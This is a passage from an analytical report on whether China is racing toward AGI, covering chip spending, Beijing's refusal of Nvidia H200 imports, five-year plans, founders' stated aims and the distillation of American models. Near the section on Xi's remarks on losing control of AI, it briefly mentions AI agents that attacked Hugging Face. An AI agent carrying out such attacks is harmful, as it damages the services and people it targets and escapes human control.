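| ByteDance | About 160 billion yuan planned for 2026 | $23 billion | All capital spending, about half of it on AI processors |
| Tencent | About 77 billion yuan in 2024 | $11 billion | All capital spending |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan over five years from 2025 | $28 billion | Loans, equity and insurance for the whole AI industry |
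| "Big Fund", third round | $47 billion | No annual figure | Chipmaking |
| Four American cloud companies | $650 billion for 2026 | $650 billion | Mostly AI data centres |

By these figures, the three Chinese companies together spend about $52 billion a year, or 8 percent of the American total. The figures cover different years, and Chinese spending has probably risen since. Wu said in September 2025 that Alibaba would spend more than its planned 380 billion yuan. But in November 2026 he warned that the new chip rules could make Alibaba scale back its long-term target for data centres.

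Only part of this money could reach frontier training, because cloud companies buy most of their hardware to serve customers. If a quarter did, the three companies would together spend about $13 billion a year on training, split among competing models. A quarter of the American total would be more than $160 billion. Little of the Bank of China's programme is likely to go to training, because state banks are reluctant to fund risky research. The Big Fund, the state's investment fund for semiconductors, pays for factories and equipment, which may lead to more training chips in later years, but it buys none now. In 2025 the central government added a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI and announced a venture fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Both are small compared with one year of American spending, and neither is only for large models.

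Money is probably not the main obstacle for the biggest companies. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that the export rules allow. At list price, the orders total more than $35 billion, twice what Alibaba's plan provides for in an average year. Companies willing to spend so much on inferior chips would surely buy better ones if they could.

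The start-ups used to have much less money. By early 2025, Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Moonshot had received $1 billion from Alibaba, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's debate. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself and 10 billion from Tencent. Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

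The controls can also leave Chinese companies short of money by raising the price of chips. At $60,000 each, the 50,000 GB300s that Liang wanted would cost an American company about $3 billion, less than half of what DeepSeek raised. In mainland China, sellers have been asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. Nobody could in practice smuggle 50,000 chips to one buyer, but if each server holds eight, that many would cost about 125 billion yuan, two and a half times what DeepSeek raised.

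### Did China have enough chips all along?

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate thought China had enough chips for several clusters of 100,000, but complained that it scattered them. The sceptic argued that "the real bottleneck" was a lack of belief in AGI, since no investor had bet heavily enough to bring the chips together.

Investors have more confidence in Chinese AI start-ups than they used to. In early 2025 none of the leading start-ups with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion, and DeepSeek is now valued at more than $50 billion. Reuters reports that DeepSeek plans to build large clusters of its own. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he would ideally spend the new money on chips within six months. The price of an H200 server has tripled in a year, which would be unlikely if many comparable chips were sitting idle. Older, weaker chips may well be idle, but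 they would be of little use for training a frontier model.

Chips are still spread thinly, though, now partly because of government decisions. Huawei divides its output among many Chinese AI companies, and the 200,000 chips in Liang's estimate would take more than a quarter of its annual supply. When Beijing began to let H200s into the country in 2026, several companies got about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of that size to those used for the GPT-4 generation of models, while American laboratories now run systems of more than 100,000 chips.

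A government in a hurry to reach AGI could have sent most of the chips to one or two laboratories, but Beijing divided them more widely. The sceptic's argument therefore still counts against the idea that the state is racing, though it now explains the companies' behaviour less well. Beijing may have had a different reason for dividing the chips, such as keeping several strong competitors alive, but that would still mean it put something ahead of speed.

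### What happened when Washington offered chips

Since 2025, the United States has twice let Nvidia sell China a chip it had blocked, and both times Beijing held its companies back from buying. These episodes are the closest thing there is to an experiment on Chinese intentions.

The first was over the H20. Washington agreed in July 2025 to let sales resume, and that month China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip. State media then called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025.

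The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use.

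Beijing's answer shifted over the following months. In January it reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In March there were further reports of Chinese approval, and Nvidia restarted production. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that by mid-May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had not delivered any. It also reported that, according to a Reuters source, buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running a finished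 model).

ByteDance and Tencent each received their first H200s, about 10,000 apiece, in August. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had to approve every purchase, and it wanted most of the licensed chips kept in Hong Kong, which was close to a refusal. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, and the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was reportedly holding would need about 625, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

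By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had booked $2.4 billion in sales of these chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, so the sales cannot have covered most of the chips in Hong Kong. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

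Beijing gave up a great deal of computing power. By the measure in the November rule, 330 of Nvidia's newer chips equal 750 H200s, and Liang counted one newer chip as four of Huawei's. By these figures, an H200 is worth about 1.8 Huawei chips, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are worth just over a million, compared with Huawei's entire 2026 output of about 750,000.

### What each view would have predicted

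The constraint view explains the behavior of the companies, which ordered the chips and paid triple for the few they could find. It explains the behavior of the state less well. By 2026 Beijing was causing part of the shortage itself, so it is no longer accurate to say that China would have had more computing power if Washington had allowed it.

For the leadership view, the refusal counts heavily against a sprint to AGI, as Chan argued, but not against a plan to lead eventually.

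On the diffusion view, Beijing cares most about having enough computing power to run AI across the economy. One of the Chinese analysts in the *Global Times* called running large language models the H200's main strength, so on this view Beijing had good reason to buy the chip for that. Instead, officials reserved their few approvals for training, probably because Chinese chips can already do much of the work of running models but struggle with training them. Even so, if Beijing cared only about using AI, it need not have made its one exception for the laboratories that build new models.

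If the Chinese government wanted to stay a close second, it should have welcomed the H200. The chip is a generation behind Blackwell, and Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of them. Buying them would have kept Chinese laboratories a fairly steady distance behind for much less than the cost of a domestic chip industry, whereas turning them down risked a longer lag.

### Giving up speed for independence

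A fifth explanation fits these details better than any of the four. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. If so, it would keep foreign chips out where Chinese ones will do, admit a few where they won't, and tighten the limits as domestic chips improve. Beijing's July instructions followed this pattern, and the Five-Year Plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" for key technologies such as chips suggests a similar priority.

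An invented example shows the tradeoff. A country makes 30 units of computing power a year and can import another 100. Its own output grows by 20 percent a year if it imports, but by 60 percent if it refuses imports, because local chipmakers then get all the customers.

| Year | Total supply with imports | Total supply without imports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 30 |
| 3 | 143 | 77 |
| 5 | 162 | 197 |
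| 7 | 190 | 503 |

The country that refuses imports has less computing power every year until the fifth, and its cumulative total does not catch up until the seventh. Refusing imports would be foolish for a government that expected AGI in three or four years and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest. It is sensible for a government that expects the contest to last decades, or that doubts whether the imports would keep coming.

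The weakness of this explanation is its assumption that refusing imports speeds up domestic production. Liang thought the problem with Chinese chips was manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out will not help it sell more this year. The policy could still help over a longer period by assuring investors that new factories will have buyers and by pushing engineers to write software for Chinese chips instead of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. According to ChinaTalk, Liang's main reason for buying from Huawei was to support a domestic hardware industry. He said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

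Beijing may also have had other motives. Officials reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States for testing could carry hidden vulnerabilities. That would be a reason to keep the H200 out of government systems, but it would not explain why they let some of the country's most valuable companies use it for training. It is harder to rule out that the refusal was a move in the trade talks, because Reuters' source said that changes on the American side, which remain unclear, had partly triggered Beijing's guidance in May.

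The refusal also did less harm than the pile of chips in Hong Kong suggests. While Beijing turned Nvidia's chips away at the border, Chinese companies kept renting them in South-east Asia, apparently without much interference. The government could protect its chipmakers at home and still leave the laboratories a supply abroad. Washington's November rule threatens that arrangement, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipments means Beijing can no longer easily reverse its refusal. Beijing had gambled that Chinese chips would be ready before it needed them for training, and the next models from Alibaba and DeepSeek will be an early sign of whether they are.

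## What the official texts commit China to

Since 2017, China's leaders have set out their aims for AI in plans, meeting summaries and speeches. Analysts who think Beijing is racing and analysts who think it isn't often quote the same documents. Some of their disagreement comes from translation, but more comes from treating a research topic in an annex, a phrase in a speech and a numbered target as equally binding on the government.

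### How specialists weigh a party text

The five-year plan is China's highest-ranking planning document. The party's Central Committee writes recommendations, the government turns them into an outline, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves it. On 20 January 2026 Xi told provincial and ministerial leaders that these plans help the party concentrate its strength on major undertakings, Xinhua reported. A State Council plan ranks lower but goes to every province and ministry as an instruction. Officials also take guidance from summaries of Politburo meetings, even brief ones. The Politburo's study sessions signal priorities but do not produce decisions.

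The next test is repetition, since a phrase that appears only once may be the work of one drafter. A phrase that recurs in several documents over several years probably reflects policy. Counting mentions of a topic also gives a rough measure of how much attention it gets. In DigiChina's forum on the current Five-Year Plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) reports that the current Politburo has devoted about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023.

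A goal also means more if it comes with money or a target that officials have to meet. Chinese plans distinguish between binding targets, which the government undertakes to reach, and "anticipatory" ones, which it expects the market to deliver. If the leadership is serious, ministries usually issue their own plans within a year or so, with deadlines and the names of responsible departments.

A goal that passes all these tests is a commitment. The leadership may still want a goal that fails them, but the state has not yet organised itself to achieve it.

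### The 2017 plan and its goal for 2030

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its first paragraph gives the purpose as building China's first-mover advantage (先发优势) in AI, and a later passage admits large gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan has goals for three dates:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
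|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels (与世界先进水平同步) | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level (世界领先水平) | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall (总体达到世界领先水平) | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 goal also includes the phrase 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, which has long been disputed. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), uses "a global innovation center". The first implies a single winner, while the second allows for several.

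Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major", so grammar alone doesn't show whether the 2030 goal is to become "the main" world centre for AI innovation or "a major" one. But the same words, 世界主要, also appear near the start of the plan, in a sentence about other countries' AI strategies. DigiChina's translation there is "the world's major developed countries", in the plural. Read the same way, the 2030 goal is to become a major world centre for AI innovation. The official English summary is weaker evidence, because official translations are sometimes milder than the Chinese, but in this case the Chinese text supports it.

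The plan is ambitious even without that phrase. Its goals move from "advanced" (先进) in 2020 to "leading" (领先) in 2030, so "leading" has to mean more than keeping up. Another goal for 2030 is to occupy the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology. The State Council was aiming for the top, though it did not say that China had to be the only country there.

The plan set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry it out, and the industry ministry soon published an action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes the action plan as one of several that filled in the details, with some concrete metrics. The provinces followed with their own plans, many of them old ones under a new label. But the national plan's section on funding gives no total, and calls only for public money to guide investment and the market to lead it.

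The plan's only numerical goals are for the size of the industry, which is a poor measure of leadership. Xi said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his July speech to the World AI Conference, that China's "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting the same industries as the plan, China reached its 2030 target about four years early, while its best models were still behind the American ones. He may have been counting more industries, since the plan's term was "core AI industry".

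### From the 2018 study session to January 2026

At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi called AI an important means of "winning the initiative in global science and technology competition" (赢得全球科技竞争主动权). He also repeated, almost word for word, the State Council plan's demand that China be ahead in theory and occupy the commanding heights of core technology. This is some of the best textual evidence for the view that China aims to lead, because the country's most powerful politician was endorsing the plan's goal in front of its other top leaders.

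The term for AGI first reached the Politburo on 28 April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out. The Politburo's regular meeting on the economy, which outranks a study session, told officials to 重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to the development of general AI", while building an environment for innovation and guarding against risks. But only local programmes and a small funding round followed, and no national AGI plan appeared.

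At the second study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" (正视差距) and redouble its efforts, and to "emphasise application" (突出应用导向). The specialists who disagreed about this session could each have cited one of these phrases. The first fits poorly with the close-second view, since a leader content to follow would have little reason to draw attention to the gap and ask for more effort. The call to emphasise application had the clearer follow-up, as the State Council issued AI+ four months later.

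The study session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries", a broader subject than AI that includes quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The speaker was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Xi said that these industries mattered for 抢占科技和产业制高点, seizing the commanding heights of science, technology and industry. Xinhua's English version, *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), uses the milder phrase "gaining a competitive edge".

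Xi was also cautious about pace. He told the Politburo to start from "objective conditions" (立足客观条件), use China's comparative advantages and pursue progress while maintaining stability. In the full text of his speech, published later, he also warned against ministries issuing conflicting policies and scattering their strength. He said that centrally controlled state-owned enterprises should become the main force in future industries. Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, so this instruction fits robotics or fusion better than frontier AI.

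### What the 2026 Five-Year Plan promises

The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, mentions general AI in a section on models and algorithms. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, gives the wording as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", where the verb is 探索 ("explore"). Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets this wording as hedging, because Beijing may not be convinced that making today's models bigger is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

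The rest of the plan supports Trivium's interpretation. The planners also propose to "explore" computing centres abroad, lighter regulation for new industries, and ways for AI to improve local health care. They seem to use the word for things they want people to try before the government decides. When they have decided, they often give a number, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power or 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G. They promise only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a serious AGI project would need.

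Johanna Costigan, a writer who took part in DigiChina's forum, pointed out that the term "general AI" appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the 2026 Government Work Report, which sets the agenda for that year. She concluded that policymakers consider general AI worth researching but not urgent.

The plan's box on frontier science includes, under brain research, a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This goes further than the line about pathways, which Costigan thought was as close as the plan came to AGI, because "build" is a much firmer verb than "explore". The 2017 plan had already called for major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence by 2030. This is good evidence for Hannas and Chang's argument that the Chinese state is pursuing general intelligence by routes that American observers rarely watch. It is weaker evidence of a race, because the promise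 is half a sentence in an item mostly about brain function and treatments for brain disease, and it has no budget or deadline of its own.

The plan's strongest language is about self-reliance. It promises "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施), which EUCLERA translates as "unconventional measures", to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key technologies. It names integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing as priorities. AI is instead in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the planners ask for stronger research and faster breakthroughs but do not mention extraordinary measures.

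The plan does not specify the measures. Trivium China found a clue in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, which compared the measures with the American and European chip acts, which use legislation, large subsidies and local-content requirements. The government has already begun to favour domestic technology in similar ways. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, told DigiChina's forum that the finance ministry had proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

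None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI. Eight are binding, and they cover schooling, the environment, and grain and energy production. The indicator closest to AI is an anticipatory (non-binding) target for the core digital industries to reach 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5 percent in 2024. China could meet all of the headline targets without narrowing the gap between its best model and America's.

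The planners also left some technical choices to companies. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, noted in the same forum that the plan gives leading enterprises "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes on state-funded projects. Companies therefore have more freedom to pursue AGI with state support, but nothing in the plan's AI chapters requires them to.

A change in wording since 2017 favours the diffusion view. The 2017 plan set the goal of occupying the commanding heights of AI science and technology. In October 2025, the Central Committee's recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan kept the competitive language but applied it to the use of AI, referring to 人工智能产业应用制高点, the commanding heights of AI's *industrial application*. The new plan also includes goals for breakthroughs in AI theory and model design.

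### Does 通用人工智能 mean AGI?

China's official commitments seem to have changed over time. The State Council's 2017 plan uses the term 通用人工智能 ("general AI") once, in a box of research topics, as part of 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". DigiChina's translators called it "common AI", and the rest of the plan suggests they were right not to write "AGI". Elsewhere, the plan uses 通用 for general-purpose chips, general-purpose software and a general computing model for swarm intelligence, none of which involves matching human ability.

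The 2017 plan did contain an ambition of that kind under another name. In a passage on "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines people and machines, it called for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Searching Chinese policy for the word AGI can therefore miss relevant texts. But the State Council was describing systems that work with people, not an AGI that could do the work alone.

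The best evidence of what the Politburo meant by its 2023 sentence is still the *People's Daily* commentary about AI that can do many tasks. *People's Daily* is the party's own newspaper, so its explanation carries weight, although a commentary cannot bind the Politburo. ChatGPT had just shown that one program could write, translate and produce computer code, and the leadership may only have been telling officials to take that kind of AI seriously.

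By 2026 this reading is harder to defend. Costigan translated the term in the Five-Year Plan as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo, in the same forum, took it to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan's next sentence supports Triolo's reading. It calls for general-purpose large language models and industry-specific models to develop together, which treats general-purpose models as something China already has. The planners would hardly need to explore pathways to AI that is merely general-purpose, so they probably meant something that doesn't exist yet, and AGI is the natural name for it. They did not say how capable it would have to be, so they may have meant something less capable than AGI as American companies define it.

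Trivium China calls the 2026 plan the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI, but the 2017 plan had already used the same Chinese term, 通用人工智能. If the term meant general-purpose AI in 2017 and AGI in 2026, Trivium is right that the idea was new, even though the term was not. The safest claim is that the 2026 plan was the first national plan to make 通用人工智能 a policy aim in its main text, since the 2017 plan included it only as one mathematical topic in a long list.

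### Xi on losing control of AI

In 2026 Xi began to talk about losing control of AI, a subject earlier plans had barely touched on. At the January study session, speaking about future industries in general, he told officials to prepare for new risks, including technology getting out of control (技术失控). At the World AI Conference on 17 July he applied the idea to AI itself, saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures "to forestall loss of control" (the official English for 防范失控). He also asked for AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), and distinguished between risks that arise within AI (内生) and risks that follow from it (衍生).

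DigiChina asked several analysts what this meant. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS said it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She cautioned that "controllable" (可控), a word Chinese officials have used for years, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought the distinction between the two kinds of risk might show that Xi worries about flaws in model design. But she thought it unclear whether the leadership shared the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

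Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expected regulation to bring more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She noted that Xi had reaffirmed his support for open-source AI despite the safety worries, and thought Beijing saw a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focused mainly on where safety came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it briefly, she said, but Xi gave it a prominent place and had also discussed it at more length at a national science conference a few days earlier. She attributed the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier. In her view, when they lagged far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as somebody else's problem. Lu also thought that Beijing wanted to be a credible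 global leader, which requires it to address other countries' concerns, though she left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

Lu's explanation is the most useful for judging intent because it connects safety with ambition. A government that expected to stay well behind would have less reason to prepare for dangers at the frontier, though one only months behind might well prepare anyway. A government could also fear losing control without believing in AGI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were dangerous enough to justify that fear without being AGI.

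The worry was not entirely new in Chinese policy. The 2017 plan proposed international research on 机器人异化, literally the "alienation" of robots, meaning machines that turn against their purpose or their makers. The 2026 plan lists interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, among the algorithms that deserve deeper research. Arcesati suggested watching whether Xi's words lead to more technical safety research, and the plan's inclusion of interpretability gives the ministries a basis for such research.

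The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the July speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. The omission may mean little, because the ministry cut nearly all of that paragraph, as well as Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily.

Xi's comparison with the horse suggests that he sees safety as a condition for speed, as Ding Xuexiang did when he talked about brakes at Davos. Xi also compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which fits Chan's view of how officials think about AI. He never mentioned artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能). He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but that message was for foreign guests and is weak evidence of how hard China intends to compete.

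### Leadership, AGI and second place under the same tests

The table applies the five tests to each possible goal.

| Test | AI leadership | AGI | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | State Council plan of 2017; Xi's Politburo speeches | A research topic in 2017; a Politburo sentence in 2023; two short passages in the Five-Year Plan | None |
| Repetition | Frequent since 2017 | Occasional, and missing from AI+ and Xi's July speech | None |
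| Money | A 60-billion-yuan AI fund and other programmes, none reserved for the frontier | No national sum announced | None |
| Targets | Size of the industry and rates of use | None | None |
| Follow-up by ministries | Extensive, mostly about applications | One small funding round; support for BIGAI | None |

The official texts show that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but not that it is willing to pay whatever it costs to reach the frontier. Chinese leaders have said for nine years that they want the commanding heights and the initiative, and no later text withdraws the 2030 goal. However, they have never defined leadership as having the best model. Their targets are for revenue and users, so a ministry can report success while Chinese laboratories remain months behind.

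The commitment to AGI is weaker. AGI has risen in status, from a box of mathematical topics to the main text of a five-year plan, but the central government has announced no budget for it and set no national target that officials would miss by neglecting it. The same plan signals much stronger support for chips.

The official texts don't commit China to second place, but this proves little, because no government would tell its officials in writing to aim for second, even if it secretly preferred that. What the leaders did write, including Xi's instruction to face up to the gap, is better evidence against the close-second view.

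The closest thing to an official endorsement of less than first place is in the Five-Year Plan's general aims for science, which call for "a leading or co-leading position" in more fields. Chinese officials describe technological progress as a move from 跟跑 (running behind) to 并跑 (running alongside) and then 领跑 (running in front). Under the plan, drawing level would count as a success, but running behind is a stage to move beyond.

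Self-reliance has stronger official backing than any of the three. The plan uses its strongest wording for it, and Xi has called for it for years. The latest round of the state's chip fund is more than five times the size of the AI fund, and the purchasing rules and electricity subsidies favour the same domestic suppliers. If these commitments reflect the state's priorities, making its own chips matters much more to it than reaching AGI first.

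## What Chinese AI companies aim at, and how they build their models

Beijing leaves most frontier research to private companies, so much of the evidence about whether China is trying to lead comes from a handful of founders. Nearly all of them say they want AGI, but their companies' conduct is more mixed. The companies do original research, but they also learn from American models (by several accounts without permission) and give away the kind of product that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

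### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek made his best-known statements about AGI when DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was paying for everything and he had no outside investors to impress. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves that a company interested only in applications could reasonably copy the design of Llama, Meta's open model, and release products quickly. DeepSeek was developing its own designs because it was aiming for AGI. In the same interview, according to AI Under Heaven, he warned that "China will forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. When he said in 2026 that AGI came before profit, he was speaking to potential investors, though he also invested a great deal of his own money.

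Eddie Wu's statements had a more obvious commercial use. In February 2025 he told investors that achieving AGI was Alibaba's ultimate goal. He reasoned that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal instead, and promised to spend more on data centres. Alibaba's shares rose about 9 percent in Hong Kong that day. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it profits when other companies believe in AI. Wu would have good reason to talk this way even if he privately doubted it.

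The founders of the start-ups were just as ambitious in the statements ChinaTalk collected in early 2025. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, was the most explicit about wanting first place, saying the company should plan for AGI and "aim to lead the world". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s. All three companies needed outside money. Several state-led funds invested in Z.ai in March 2025, and both Z.ai and MiniMax have since sold shares to the public.

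Promising AGI used to be a poor way to raise money in China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. In early 2024 Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional". He softened only after DeepSeek's success, saying in February 2025 that the company was almost making him believe in AGI. Founders who talked about AGI before 2025 were therefore probably sincere. Such talk is weaker evidence of sincerity now that investors reward it.

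The best-known doubter is Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, who said that the most powerful AI of the day was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to get there. Yet Baidu still builds its own foundation models, while 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has backed away from doing so. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is one of only four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI data in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A company can build a model that large because its customers want a better one, whatever its chief executive thinks about AGI.

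| Company | Stated aim | What it has built or plans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI before profit | New model designs since 2024; large clusters of its own planned |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | Qwen models above 2 trillion parameters; models of 5 to 10 trillion planned |
| Moonshot | AGI | K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters; a major release about every six months |
| Z.ai | AGI, and to lead the world | GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, behind schedule |
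| ByteDance | Frontier intelligence of its own | A highly regarded video model; language models that trail some smaller rivals' |
| Baidu | No promise of AGI; its chief executive doubts that anyone knows the way | ERNIE 5.0, above 2 trillion parameters |

These plans show that the companies want better models, but a fast follower also has to keep building bigger models, so the plans don't show that any of the companies expects to get ahead of the Americans. An important discovery that one of them made before anyone else would be better evidence.

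### An original method and what it saved

DeepSeek has done this at least once, with multi-head latent attention, a method it introduced in its V2 model in May 2024. For each token a language model processes, every layer computes sets of numbers called keys and values. The model uses the keys to find the earlier tokens that matter and the values to get information from them. It stores both to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, the stored keys and values fill much of the chip's fast memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

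V2 has 128 "attention heads" in each layer, which detect different kinds of connection in the text. In an ordinary design, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token, so each layer would store 32,768 numbers per token (128 × 2 × 128). DeepSeek's method compresses these into 576 numbers, about 98 percent fewer, from which the model can recover what each head needs. Other developers had saved memory by making heads share keys and values, which usually reduced quality somewhat. DeepSeek reported that its method performed better than the ordinary design.

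DeepSeek also compared V2 with its previous large model, which already shared keys and values between heads. V2's store of keys and values was 93.3 percent smaller, partly because DeepSeek used fewer bits for each number, and V2 could produce up to 5.76 times as much text in the same time. Training cost 42.5 percent less, mostly because V2 uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, rather than because of the smaller store.

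Moonshot later used DeepSeek's attention method in Kimi K2. The method made models cheaper to run but did not give them a new kind of ability. AI Under Heaven argues that this is typical, and that Chinese laboratories lead the world in efficiency research but mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones. Tang Jie has similarly criticised Chinese breakthroughs for optimising AI models without developing their underlying principles, and has said that China now has to work on the "intelligence ceiling".

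A laboratory with too few chips gains more from efficiency than one with plenty, so this pattern is what we would expect under the constraint view. It would also suit a country that mainly wanted cheap AI in every factory. The pattern is weak evidence that the laboratories prefer to follow, since they have had much less computing power for the expensive experiments that might produce a new ability.

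### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error of teaching a model what a good answer looks like. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

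In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. By September Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI reported stopping a similar attempt to copy its models' hidden reasoning, and linked some of the activity to people connected with Moonshot.

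In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, but the agencies also accepted that it is a legitimate research technique.

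Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the quality of K3. In July it told China's *National Business Daily* that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. The same month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of improperly using Anthropic's latest model to train K3. Moonshot could have both changed the architecture and used distillation. When Reuters asked Moonshot and Z.ai about the subject in November, neither responded immediately.

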